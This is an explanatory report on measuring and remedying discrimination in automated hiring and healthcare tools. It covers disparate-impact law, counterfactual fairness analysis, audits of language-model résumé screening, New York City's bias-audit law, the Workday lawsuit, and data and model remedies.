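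The opinion has a point about paperwork. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose process has a disparate impact is expected to validate it. The documentation for a single validation study includes 19 to 34 "essential" items, depending on the type of study, and a small firm would struggle to produce it.

The EEOC now plans to withdraw the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but that no final rule had yet appeared. Withdrawal would not change how other agencies use the Guidelines.

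Only Congress can remove disparate impact from Title VII, and courts don't have to follow the opinion. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that employers remain liable under Title VII and under state and local laws. Many states have been amending their laws to allow disparate-impact claims, according to Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*. Private lawsuits such as the one against Workday, and New York City's audit law, also give employers reasons to know their selection rates. The experts interviewed in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep analysing those rates.

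European law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination from indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule disadvantages a group without an objective justification. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 with duties that take effect in stages, adds obligations for "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, credit, education and law enforcement. Stanford MS&E 125 summarises these obligations as bias monitoring, data governance and human oversight. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or a counterfactual test, so providers have to choose and justify their own.

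### A form for joint reporting

A joint report should start with the observed rates, including the numbers behind them. It should cover every group, because Title VII protects majority and minority groups alike. For a gap between two rates, an approximate 95% interval is

(p_G − p_B) ± 1.96 · √[p_G(1 − p_G)/n_G + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B],

where p is each group's rate and n is its denominator. For Model 1, this gives:

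| Model 1 | Blue | Green | Gap in points, Green minus Blue (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% | −20 (−24 to −16) |
| True positive rate | 400 / 500 = 80% | 240 / 400 = 60% | −20 (−26 to −14) |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 60 / 600 = 10% | −10 (−14 to −6) |
| Positive predictive value | 400 / 500 = 80% | 240 / 300 = 80% | 0 (−6 to 6) |

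The intervals treat these 2,000 people as a sample of the applicants the company might receive. They don't account for mistakes in the company's records of who was qualified.

The second part of the form covers the counterfactual analysis. Suppose the company runs Model 1 twice on all 2,000 files, changing only the recorded group. The model selects 900 files when they are marked Blue and 700 when they are marked Green.

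| Entry | Model 1 |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual in the paired test | Would the decision change if the same file carried the other group, with the certificate and everything else left alone? |
| Result | Selection is 10 points lower when the files are marked Green (35% against 45%). |
| Causal graph | Group affects the certificate and the decision, and the certificate affects the decision. There are no confounders. |
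| Effects on the selection gap (95% intervals) | Direct: −10 points (−14 to −6). Through the certificate: −10 points (−12 to −8). Spurious: 0, by assumption. |
| Main alternative graph | Family region explains who holds the certificate. The certificate's 10 points are then spurious. |
| Bounds for individuals | A Blue certificate holder has a 70% chance of selection. As a Green applicant, she would have had a chance of between 10% and 43%. |
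| Agreement or conflict | The selection rates and the paired test both show a disadvantage for Green applicants, but the test accounts for only half of the gap. Equal positive predictive values do not rule out the direct effect. |
| Still unknown | Do schools in Green neighbourhoods offer the certificate course? Do people need the certificate to do the job? |

The form lists only one alternative graph because the paired test has ruled out the one in which the software ignores group. The entry on agreement or conflict should give both results and explain why they differ. It should not combine them into a single score, because an average of a 20-point gap and a 10-point effect would not describe anything real.

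### What the software does and what it leaves to the user

Standard statistical software can produce the table of rates. For causal effects, Mahajan's package, CausalFairnessInAction, splits a gap in selection rates into direct, indirect and spurious effects, splits a gap in error rates, and, following Kusner's definition, estimates whether each person's prediction would change. The last analysis takes about a second per person, or roughly half an hour for the company's 2,000 applicants.

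Users have to supply the protected attribute, the mediators and any confounders. For the individual analysis, they also have to supply a full causal graph. The package averages the two possible directions of comparison, so it would report 12.5 points for the variant of Model 1 in which the direct effect was 15 points starting from Blue applicants and 10 starting from Green ones. It doesn't include statistical tests, so users have to calculate their own intervals.

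The package's analysis of error rates needs particular care because it describes a different model from the one in use. To avoid the problem that Zhang and Bareinboim found with prior convictions, the package drops all mediators and analyzes a model trained without them. On the Adult data, this retrained model predicted a low income for everyone, so there was no error-rate gap to explain.

The paper's law school results also show why users should compare the outputs. Mahajan found that predicted grades were 0.978 points higher for white students than for black students. But in the individual analysis, changing a student's race altered the prediction by only 0.001, and the paper calls the model counterfactually fair. The graph had no confounders, so the individual changes should average to the whole group gap. Either one of the estimates is wrong or the two analyses measured different things.

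Mahajan describes the package as open source and says the code is forthcoming, but *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* reported in 2026 that the package was not publicly available. That paper presents another tool, FairMind, which has public code and a web interface. FairMind calculates the effects with fixed formulas and passes only the results to a language model, which writes a report in plain English. When the researchers gave a language model the raw data instead, it miscalculated the total effect, and it could handle only a small dataset of 395 students.

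FairMind analyses the outcomes in a dataset, so a company checking its software must supply the software's decisions as the outcome. The user must also decide which variables are mediators and which are confounders, and the tool assumes nothing important is missing. A fluent report can make those choices easy to overlook.

Even the observed gap needs checking. In the paper's two analyses of the Adult data, the gender gap was about 19 points with the first graph and 17 with the second, although a causal graph can't change an observed rate. The gaps probably differ because FairMind smooths its estimates by adding an imaginary case to every possible combination of characteristics, and the second analysis had many more combinations. Users should therefore calculate the observed rates directly from the records and check that the effects add up to the same gap.

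## What have audits of AI hiring tools found with each measure?

Researchers usually audit AI hiring tools with paired tests on invented or edited résumés, because they rarely have access to an employer's records. Evidence about selection rates among real applicants comes mainly from audits that New York City requires. More may come from the lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications.

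### Paired résumés and McNemar's test

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models from eight providers. The researchers wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only the names differed, one typical of white Americans and the other of Black Americans. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

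A pair in which both profiles get the same answer tells us nothing about which name the model favours. The evidence is in the discordant pairs, where one profile gets a yes and the other a no. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-coded name gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-coded name does. With n pairs in total, the gap in callback rates is (b − c) / n. McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain:

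χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either name, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names, and χ² is about 186. Human recruiters showed a slightly smaller gap, 1.6 points, in a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies.

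None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-coded names. Nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. For the other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from 2026, Gao and colleagues could not distinguish the gap from zero. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

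This is good evidence that a preference for White-coded names is not a fixed property of language models, but weaker evidence of a trend over time, because only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. The test also differed from real screening in that the models saw the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date of the advertisement, but no description of the work.

The table gives the discordant pairs for three models, because the gap doesn't show how many decisions change with the name. For the last two models, the split follows from the published totals and gaps.

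| Model | Only the White-coded name gets a yes | Only the Black-coded name gets a yes | Share of pairs that differ | Gap in points, White minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 15% of pairs, five times its gap between races, because most of the differences cancelled out. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since two names also differ in other ways and a language model may answer differently when given the same file twice. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but they report no reruns of unchanged files. Random variation could explain part of the 15%, but it doesn't explain the gaps, because it would not consistently favour one race.

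### Repeated runs as a baseline

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) measured this random variation directly. The study used 572 real CVs without names, divided into 11 pools of 41 to 65 candidates, one pool for each job. Four models scored every CV from 0 to 100, and the five highest-scoring CVs in each pool formed a shortlist. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, generate text. The other two, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which choose among fixed answers without generating text.

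For a baseline, the researchers scored the unchanged CVs seven times. They averaged the scores to form a reference shortlist, then counted how many of its members were missing from each run's shortlist. For the paired test, they added one line to the top of a CV, such as "Gender: Female" or a name, and rescored only that CV. They then counted how many of the originally shortlisted candidates dropped off the list.

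| Model | Typical variation in a CV's score between runs | Shortlist changes with no edit | Shortlisted candidates who dropped off after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 points | 29.6% | 24.5% to 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 points | 18.3% | 3.7% to 14.8% |
| JEV | 0.50 points | 2.9% | 0.0% to 8.2% |
| Laya | 0.00 points | 0.0% | 11.8% to 23.5% |

In single runs of GPT-6 Luna on each version, adding "Gender: Female" removed 37.0% of shortlisted candidates, and adding "Gender: Male" also removed 37.0%. Simply running the model again changed 29.6% of the shortlist, so the result for "Gender: Female" is less alarming than it would look on its own.

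For GPT-6.1 Sol, the edits appear to change the shortlist less than rerunning the model on unchanged CVs does. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because every score in the pool can move in a rerun, whereas an edit gives only one CV a new score. A fairer baseline would rescore one unchanged CV at a time and keep its competitors' scores fixed. Until someone does that, the safest comparison is between groups that received the same kind of edit. With GPT-6 Luna, 50.0% of shortlisted candidates lost their places when their CVs stated that they were Asian, compared with 38.9% when their CVs stated that they were White, a difference of about six people.

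Laya gives the same score on every rerun, but almost any added line moved candidates down one or two places, whichever group the line named. With reruns as the only baseline, an auditor could mistake that drop for an effect of the group named. Auditors should therefore also test an edit that has nothing to do with group.

Neither GPT model showed a statistically significant average effect of any demographic edit on scores or ranks. JEV showed several, the largest being 0.37 points in favour of candidates whose CVs stated an African origin. It would be wrong to conclude that JEV is more biased. We can estimate how large an effect each model's random variation could hide. If a CV's score varies by σ between runs, the difference between two versions varies by σ√2, and the 95% margin of error for the average over 572 CVs is about

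1.96 · σ√2 / √572.

For JEV this margin is about 0.06 points, so an effect of 0.37 points stands out. For GPT-6 Luna it is about 0.48 points, so an effect that size could easily go unnoticed. Scoring each version seven times and averaging the scores would reduce the GPT-6 Luna margin to about 0.18 points. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore warn that the null results for the GPT models do not mean the models are unbiased.

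### Averages that hide the tails

Averages also hide opposite effects on different candidates, because these cancel out, and more runs would not solve that problem. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked for such effects in tools that summarise résumés for recruiters. Four language models wrote nearly a million summaries of 1,073 synthetic résumés, with each résumé shown under eight names that signalled different combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a final sentence on how well the applicant suited the job.

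On average, the summaries hardly changed with the applicant's name. Their average length differed by less than one word between any two groups, and their tone was almost identical. But the final sentence sometimes changed a great deal. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, Llama-3.1-8B wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" under a Black man's name. A classifier that rates how far a sentence presents someone as taking charge, from 0 to 1, gave the first version 0.08 and the second 0.90.

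Nghiem and colleagues also ran every prompt twice with the same name. They called a difference large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between these reruns. In the three open models, changing the name produced large differences more often than rerunning did. In GPT-4o-mini, the two produced large differences about equally often.

They then had two language models rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. If k of an applicant's eight versions score at least 6, the chance that two versions picked at random fall on different sides of that cut-off is

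k(8 − k) / 28.

For example, if one version is above the cut-off and seven are below, the chance is 25%. The table shows the average over 5,000 sets of eight versions, with summaries written by Gemma.

| What the rater saw | Rated by GPT-4o-mini | Rated by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The final sentence of the summary | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the raters saw the résumé, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the final sentence of the summary, its results did not differ significantly between groups, but more of its decisions changed when the name changed. An auditor who compared only group averages would therefore prefer the version in which an applicant's result was less stable. That version is the least realistic, though, since few recruiters would read only one sentence. With the whole summary,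 decisions changed about as often as with the résumé.

The percentages also include changes that would have happened without a change of name. In between 72% and 88% of the cases where changing the name made a large difference to the final sentence, rerunning the same name did too. Changing the name seems mostly to affect cases that were already unstable. Kusner's definition of counterfactual fairness compares probabilities, so a random change does not violate it unless the name alters how likely each result is. But a candidate who loses an interview to chance still has a complaint, and an employer can find many of these cases simply by running the same file twice and can send unstable results to a person.

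### Selection rates under New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary is public. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that audits normally use records from the tool's actual use, sometimes by other employers. Auditors report selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They also divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio, which is the figure the four-fifths rule applies to. The law doesn't require any particular ratio.

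Most published impact ratios are favorable. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study, found 13 audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. But a fifth of the ratios had missing information, and employers have wide discretion to decide that the law doesn't cover their software, so the published audits may come from employers who expected good results.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year searching for these documents and collected 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report suggests that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, because applicants don't have to state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues show that tools that appear to pass the four-fifths rule could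 often fail it, depending on the race or sex of the applicants with missing data. Model 3 in the hiring example is an extreme case because its ratio is exactly 0.8. If one more rejected applicant was Green but had left the question blank, the true ratio would be below 0.8.

The law has a separate measure for tools that score applicants instead of selecting them. Auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that this misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose half of 1,000 Blue and half of 1,000 Green applicants score above the median, but the 200 highest scores all belong to Blue applicants. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity, but a company that interviews the top 10% would interview 200 Blue applicants and no Green ones. Averages can hide differences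 at the extremes in both group metrics and paired tests.

Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Even a complete and accurate audit under this law would contain no error rates or counterfactual test, so it would not show what caused any gap between groups.

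### The lawsuit against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). He and the other plaintiffs allege that the software learns from employers' existing staff and disproportionately harms Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications.

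The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that Workday also failed to get the claims under California law dismissed. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes. Workday filed its opposition on November 10, and the hearing is set for March 9, 2027. The court has not ruled on whether the software discriminates.

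Both sides' arguments show how hard it is to infer a group rate from individual rejections. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who put 2024 applications at more than 356 million and job offers at more than 27 million, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. Rejection is the usual result for everyone, so even a long run of rejections doesn't establish a difference between groups.

In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people in the age claim. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the age claim lacks the most basic group metric.

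Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker. People join a suit like this because employers rejected them, so we would expect them to report rejections from both kinds of employer. It would be more informative to check whether the gap in selection rates between groups is larger where employers use the feature, or grew after they switched it on.

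A paired test of the software could help with a different part of the case by showing whether the features respond to signals of race or age in an applicant's file. The plaintiffs say that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, may have signalled his race, so a test that changed only his name would miss that signal.

### Both measures on the same people

The clearest way to compare the two measures is to calculate both for the same people. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) appears to do this. The researchers, from the staffing company ManpowerGroup and the Indian Institute of Technology, Hyderabad, created 100 synthetic candidates for each of five jobs, with nine variants that signalled characteristics such as age, gender or disability. They calculated nine metrics, including an impact ratio.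 Between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved on or off a ten-person shortlist when the signal changed, and the impact ratios ranged from 0.84 to 0.92.

However, these impact ratios measure how many of the ten originally shortlisted candidates stayed on the shortlist in each variant, not how selection rates differed. The researchers ranked the same 100 candidates each time, rather than different groups of people, and always shortlisted ten, so the selection rate was 10% whatever the signal. A tool that reshuffled candidates at random would fail on this measure without disadvantaging any group, but one that strongly penalised disability could pass, because it would penalise every candidate in that variant equally.

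*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* compares different people. Its author trained one scoring model on the Adult census data and another on the COMPAS data. The audit changes each person's protected attributes to those of the advantaged group and subtracts the new score from the original, so the shift is negative if the person's own attributes lowered their score. The paper reports that the average shifts reproduce the disparity between groups.

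| Data and attribute | Average shift, advantaged group | Average shift, disadvantaged group | Difference between the shifts | Gap in favourable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | +7.5 points | −8.0 points | 15.4 points | 17.0 percentage points |
| Adult, race | +3.6 points | −4.3 points | 7.9 points | 8.7 percentage points |
| COMPAS, race | 0.0 points | −1.2 points | 1.2 points | 27.2 percentage points |

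The agreement on Adult looks impressive, but much of it follows from the design. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of a person's features. The gap in average scores between two groups then has two parts:

gap in scores = Σ wⱼ · (group difference in protected feature j) + Σ wᵢ · (group difference in other feature i).

The difference between the average shifts equals the first sum, so it resembles the whole gap whenever the first sum is large compared with the second. The author made this likely by giving the Adult model each person's sex, race and age group and only a few other facts, such as education and working hours. The paper says its main findings "follow from the construction".

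COMPAS is an example of the second sum dominating. It has the largest group gap in the table and by far the smallest shift, presumably because age and prior offences account for most of the gap. If the author had left the protected attributes out of the models, every shift would have been zero, but group gaps could have remained, as in Model 3.

Even on Adult, the figures for sex don't isolate the effect of sex. Setting a man's recorded sex to male changes nothing, so men's average shift of +7.5 points must come from race or age, probably age. The audit treats people under 40 as the advantaged group, but in these data older people tend to earn more, so many of them lose points when the audit lowers their recorded age.

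Reversing every decision that the protected attributes had changed raised women's rate of favourable decisions on Adult from 8% to 45% of men's rate. On COMPAS, it raised the rate for black defendants from 65% to 70% of the rate for white defendants. The rest of each gap comes through the other features, which this audit does not change.

### What identical résumés cannot reveal about unequal real ones

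A paired test holds qualifications equal, but real applicants' qualifications often differ. The results above therefore do not show how large a disparity the same tools would produce in practice, even if it came entirely from a reaction to names.

Suppose some software deducts 2 points from any file with a Green name and selects everyone who scores at least 60. The deduction changes the outcome only for people who would otherwise have scored from 60 to just under 62. If 30 of the 1,000 files in a paired test are in that range, the test shows a gap of 3 percentage points. If 150 of 1,000 real Green applicants are in that range, the software rejects 15% of them because of the deduction. The figures differ because the test files included fewer borderline cases. A test with only excellent candidates, or only very weak ones, might show no gap.

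An employer can avoid this problem by running the paired test on its own applicants' files, as the company did with Model 1, but outside researchers generally can't. Ul Haq and colleagues caution that their experiments do not measure disparate impact on actual applicants, and they recommend auditing such a tool with real applicant data before anyone uses it.

Tests with identical résumés also can't show whether a tool recognises good candidates equally well in each group. Ul Haq and colleagues tested accuracy separately, using CVs that came with judgments of each candidate's suitability for the job. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 54% of the suitable candidates. The dataset came with a placeholder instead of candidates' names, so the study could not compare error rates between groups. Like the aptitude test, a model could treat every pair of names identically and still miss more of the suitable candidates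 in one group. Detecting this would require records of real applicants whose qualifications differ.

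## Which patterns call for changes to data, model or institutions?

After measuring group rates and running counterfactual tests, a company still has to decide what to change. It can change the model, or it can change the data by recording new facts about applicants, collecting more examples or predicting a different outcome. The change may also have to come from institutions, such as the schools that offer a course or the company's own job requirements. The table lists common patterns, each with a check to make before adopting a remedy.

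| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check | Candidate remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal selection rates, and the paired test shows an effect (Model 1) | The software reacts to group, and applicants' qualifications may also differ | Rerun unchanged files, then split the gap | Remove the direct effect, then look at what remains |
| Unequal selection rates, but no effect in the paired test (Model 3) | A requirement that fewer members of one group meet, or a signal the test left alone | Does the requirement predict performance? Do other signals, such as dialect, change decisions? | Replace the requirement, widen access to it or change the selection policy |
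| Equal selection rates, but the paired test shows an effect (Model 2) | Deliberate compensation, or training that equalised the rates | Did anyone choose this, and is it lawful? | Keep it only if both answers are yes, and otherwise treat the software like Model 3 |
| Equal selection rates, but unequal error rates (the aptitude test) | Less informative features, too few examples or an unsuitable model for one group | Split the error gap into noise, variance and bias | New variables, more examples or a different type of model |
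| Accurate predictions, but people with the same score differ in need or ability | The recorded outcome is a poor stand-in | Compare the scores with other measures of the outcome | Predict something else |
| Error gap only in recorded outcomes | Past decisions changed the outcomes | Estimate outcomes without the intervention | Correct the evaluation before changing the model |
| A gap in a small group | Chance | What is the smallest gap this many people could reveal? | Collect more records first |

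It makes sense to rule out chance first. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) uses a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones, and calculates the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size.

### Removing the direct effect

For Model 1, the company can start by removing the direct effect, which turns the software into Model 3 and cuts the selection gap from 20 points to 10.

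A company that can't alter its vendor's software may still be able to run it twice on each file, once with each group, and average the two scores:

f̂(x) = ½ [f(x, Blue) + f(x, Green)].

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) proposes this averaging for models that outsiders can't retrain. Anthis and Veitch used it in their experiment. Averaging Model 1's selection chances gives everyone with the certificate a 65% chance and everyone without it a 15% chance. The company would select 45% of Blue applicants and 35% of Green ones, so the gap is again 10 points.

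Arévalo and Oliva tested the method on three datasets with three types of model. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original, and the gap in selection rates shrank by at most 38%. They also prove that averaging achieves demographic parity "under mild assumptions". Those assumptions can't hold for Model 1, because more Blue applicants hold the certificate. Averaging also doesn't help if the software picks up group from an applicant's dialect, because both runs use the same text.

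*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that can remove indirect effects too. It either removes every effect of the protected attribute on what a language model generates or keeps the pathways that the user accepts as business necessities. For some choices of pathway, the data don't determine the answer, so the method assumes that people would keep their rank if their group changed. In Silva's test-score example, this means setting the correlation ρ to 1, which no data can confirm.

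### What to do about the certificate

Whether the remaining 10-point gap is a fault depends on whether the certificate predicts performance. Suppose that, in both groups, 70% of applicants with the certificate and 20% of those without it are qualified. Then 50% of Blue and 40% of Green applicants are qualified, which matches the company's records. Model 3's selection rates for applicants with and without the certificate then equal their qualification rates, so the selection gap between the groups equals the gap in qualification.

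An employer could call this a business necessity. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish two versions of that defence. Under weak business necessity, the certificate may affect the score as much as it affects real outcomes, but the cut-off must not add to that effect. Strong business necessity allows the cut-off to add to it. If the company hired everyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, it would hire every certificate holder and nobody else. The gap would grow to 20 points (60% against 40%), which only the strong version would allow.

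If the certificate adds little to what the rest of an application predicts, the company should replace it, perhaps with a short sample of the work, and check the replacement for gaps too.

If the certificate does predict performance, dropping it would mean hiring more people who can't do the job. The company could instead pay for the course, accept other proof of the same skills, or hire people without the certificate and train them. Silva makes a related argument about loans and university places. A bank that turns down an applicant who is unlikely to repay may think it is protecting them from debt, but this assumes that the applicant must bear most of the cost of failure. Public or charitable funds could cover part of the risk, and a university could make it easy for struggling students to move to another programme. An employer might similarly offer a paid trial period.

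Model 2 offsets the certificate gap by favouring Green applicants. The company should find out whether anyone intended this, because training a model to equalise selection rates can produce the same result by accident. Ferrara describes a test for such cases, in which a separate model predicts each person's group from how much each feature contributed to the decision. If its predictions are better than chance, the software has treated the groups differently. This test would also flag Model 3, because the certificate raises more Blue scores than Green ones, but a paired test can tell the two models apart.

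The compensation might be unlawful even if the company intended it. Under *Ricci*, an employer that takes race into account to avoid disparate impact needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. Title VII also bars employers from using different cut-off scores for different groups on employment tests. If the company removes the extra points, Model 2 becomes Model 3 and the certificate gap reappears.

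### Bias, variance and noise

Error-rate gaps need a different diagnosis. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, introduced one that separates three sources of error in each group:

- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible prediction from the recorded features would make.
- **Bias** is the error that arises because the models a method typically produces differ from that best prediction.
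- **Variance** is the error that arises because a model trained on one particular sample differs from the typical one.

"Bias" here is a statistical term and doesn't mean prejudice. The gap in error rates is the sum of the three differences:

Error(G) − Error(B) = [Noise(G) − Noise(B)] + [Bias(G) − Bias(B)] + [Variance(G) − Variance(B)].

For yes-or-no predictions, each term has a weight. For example, the weight on variance is negative where the typical prediction is wrong, because a different prediction would be right.

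Each source calls for a different remedy. A difference in bias suggests that the type of model suits one group better, as when a straight line fits Blue applicants' data but not Green applicants'. The company should then try a more flexible model. A difference in variance often means that one group has too few examples, so the company should collect more. A difference in noise means that the features are less informative about one group, so the company needs new variables.

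The errors in the aptitude test example come entirely from noise. The most accurate rule, selecting everyone who passed, gives the wrong result for 100 of 1,000 Blue applicants and 340 of 1,000 Green ones, a gap of 24 percentage points. More records of the same kind or a better algorithm won't reduce these errors. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can equalise errors only by using more information or by adding bias or variance, which usually makes predictions worse for someone. A record of the skills that Green applicants learned at work might close some of the gap.

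To estimate what more data would achieve, Chen and colleagues train a model on samples of increasing size n and fit a curve to each group's error:

error = α · n^(−β) + δ.

The first term shrinks as the sample grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

They tried this on the Adult census data with a model that did not use gender. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned over $50,000 and 38.8% of the men, a gap of 6 points. Its false positive rate was 3.3% for women and 11.1% for men, a gap of about 8 points. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the false negative gap by 40%. But the curves suggested that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave a false negative gap of about 4 points and would not narrow the false positive gap.

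Chen and colleagues then looked for subgroups where new variables might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. They suggest that "manager" may be too broad a category and that more detailed job titles could reduce the difference.

The size of the noise is the least certain part of this analysis. All the methods Chen and colleagues tried estimated more noise for men, but one put men's noise at no more than 4% and another at no less than 10%. They also leave biased labels out of the analysis, so a company can't use it to find out whether its record of who was qualified is wrong.

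### When more data helps and when it hurts

Chen and colleagues' advice on sample size assumes that new examples come from the same population as the old ones. But a hospital that wants more records often has to get them from other hospitals, whose patients differ from its own. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) tested the effect of adding such records. Irene Chen co-wrote both papers.

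Researchers used intensive care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients, then added 1,000 more from either the same hospital or one of the others, and measured how accuracy changed for each racial group. At one hospital, extra data from any source made the model more accurate overall and for White and Black patients, but less accurate for those recorded as "Other". At another, accuracy rose overall but sometimes fell sharply for Black patients, even when the new data came from the same hospital.

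Three sensible ways to choose a data source did not reliably predict which additions would help a group: picking the source with the highest share of patients from that group, the one with the most such patients, or the one whose patients were most similar.

A better guide was mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that the model marks positive and the share that has the outcome. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 18%, at least 8% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Additions that reduced this discrepancy tended to improve accuracy for minority groups. This explains why some additions help, but it is less useful for choosing among them, because a hospital can calculate the discrepancy only after training the model on the new data and testing it on patients with known outcomes. At that point it could measure accuracy directly.

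The study also tested recalibrating each model afterwards so that its scores matched actual rates. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best and worst choices of added data.

| | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best addition | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best addition, recalibrated | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Worst addition | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst addition, recalibrated | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

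Tan, Shen and Chen conclude that combining added data with recalibration improves both the best and the worst cases on average. In their figures, however, the worst case improved only for White patients. Recalibration made it slightly worse for Black patients and much worse for the "Other" group. One reason may be that they recalibrated on only 200 patients, few of whom would have come from the smaller groups.

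The figures for the "Other" group are imprecise. At 11 of the 12 hospitals, a test set of 400 patients would include only about 8 to 32 people from this group, so one patient could change the group's accuracy by 3 points or more in a single test. The study averaged over five tests, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A hospital that borrows data should check the results for each group and expect wide margins of error for small groups.

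### Predicting the wrong outcome

Extra data doesn't help if the model predicts the wrong thing. The best-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care and used it as a stand-in for illness. But Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them.

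Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An auditor who compared predictions with recorded costs would have missed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of healthcare data, notes that the models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. The problem appears only when someone compares the scores with another measure of need, such as the number of chronic conditions. The study tests a tool for choosing among such measures, comparing three possible outcomes to predict (active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs) using only 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available.

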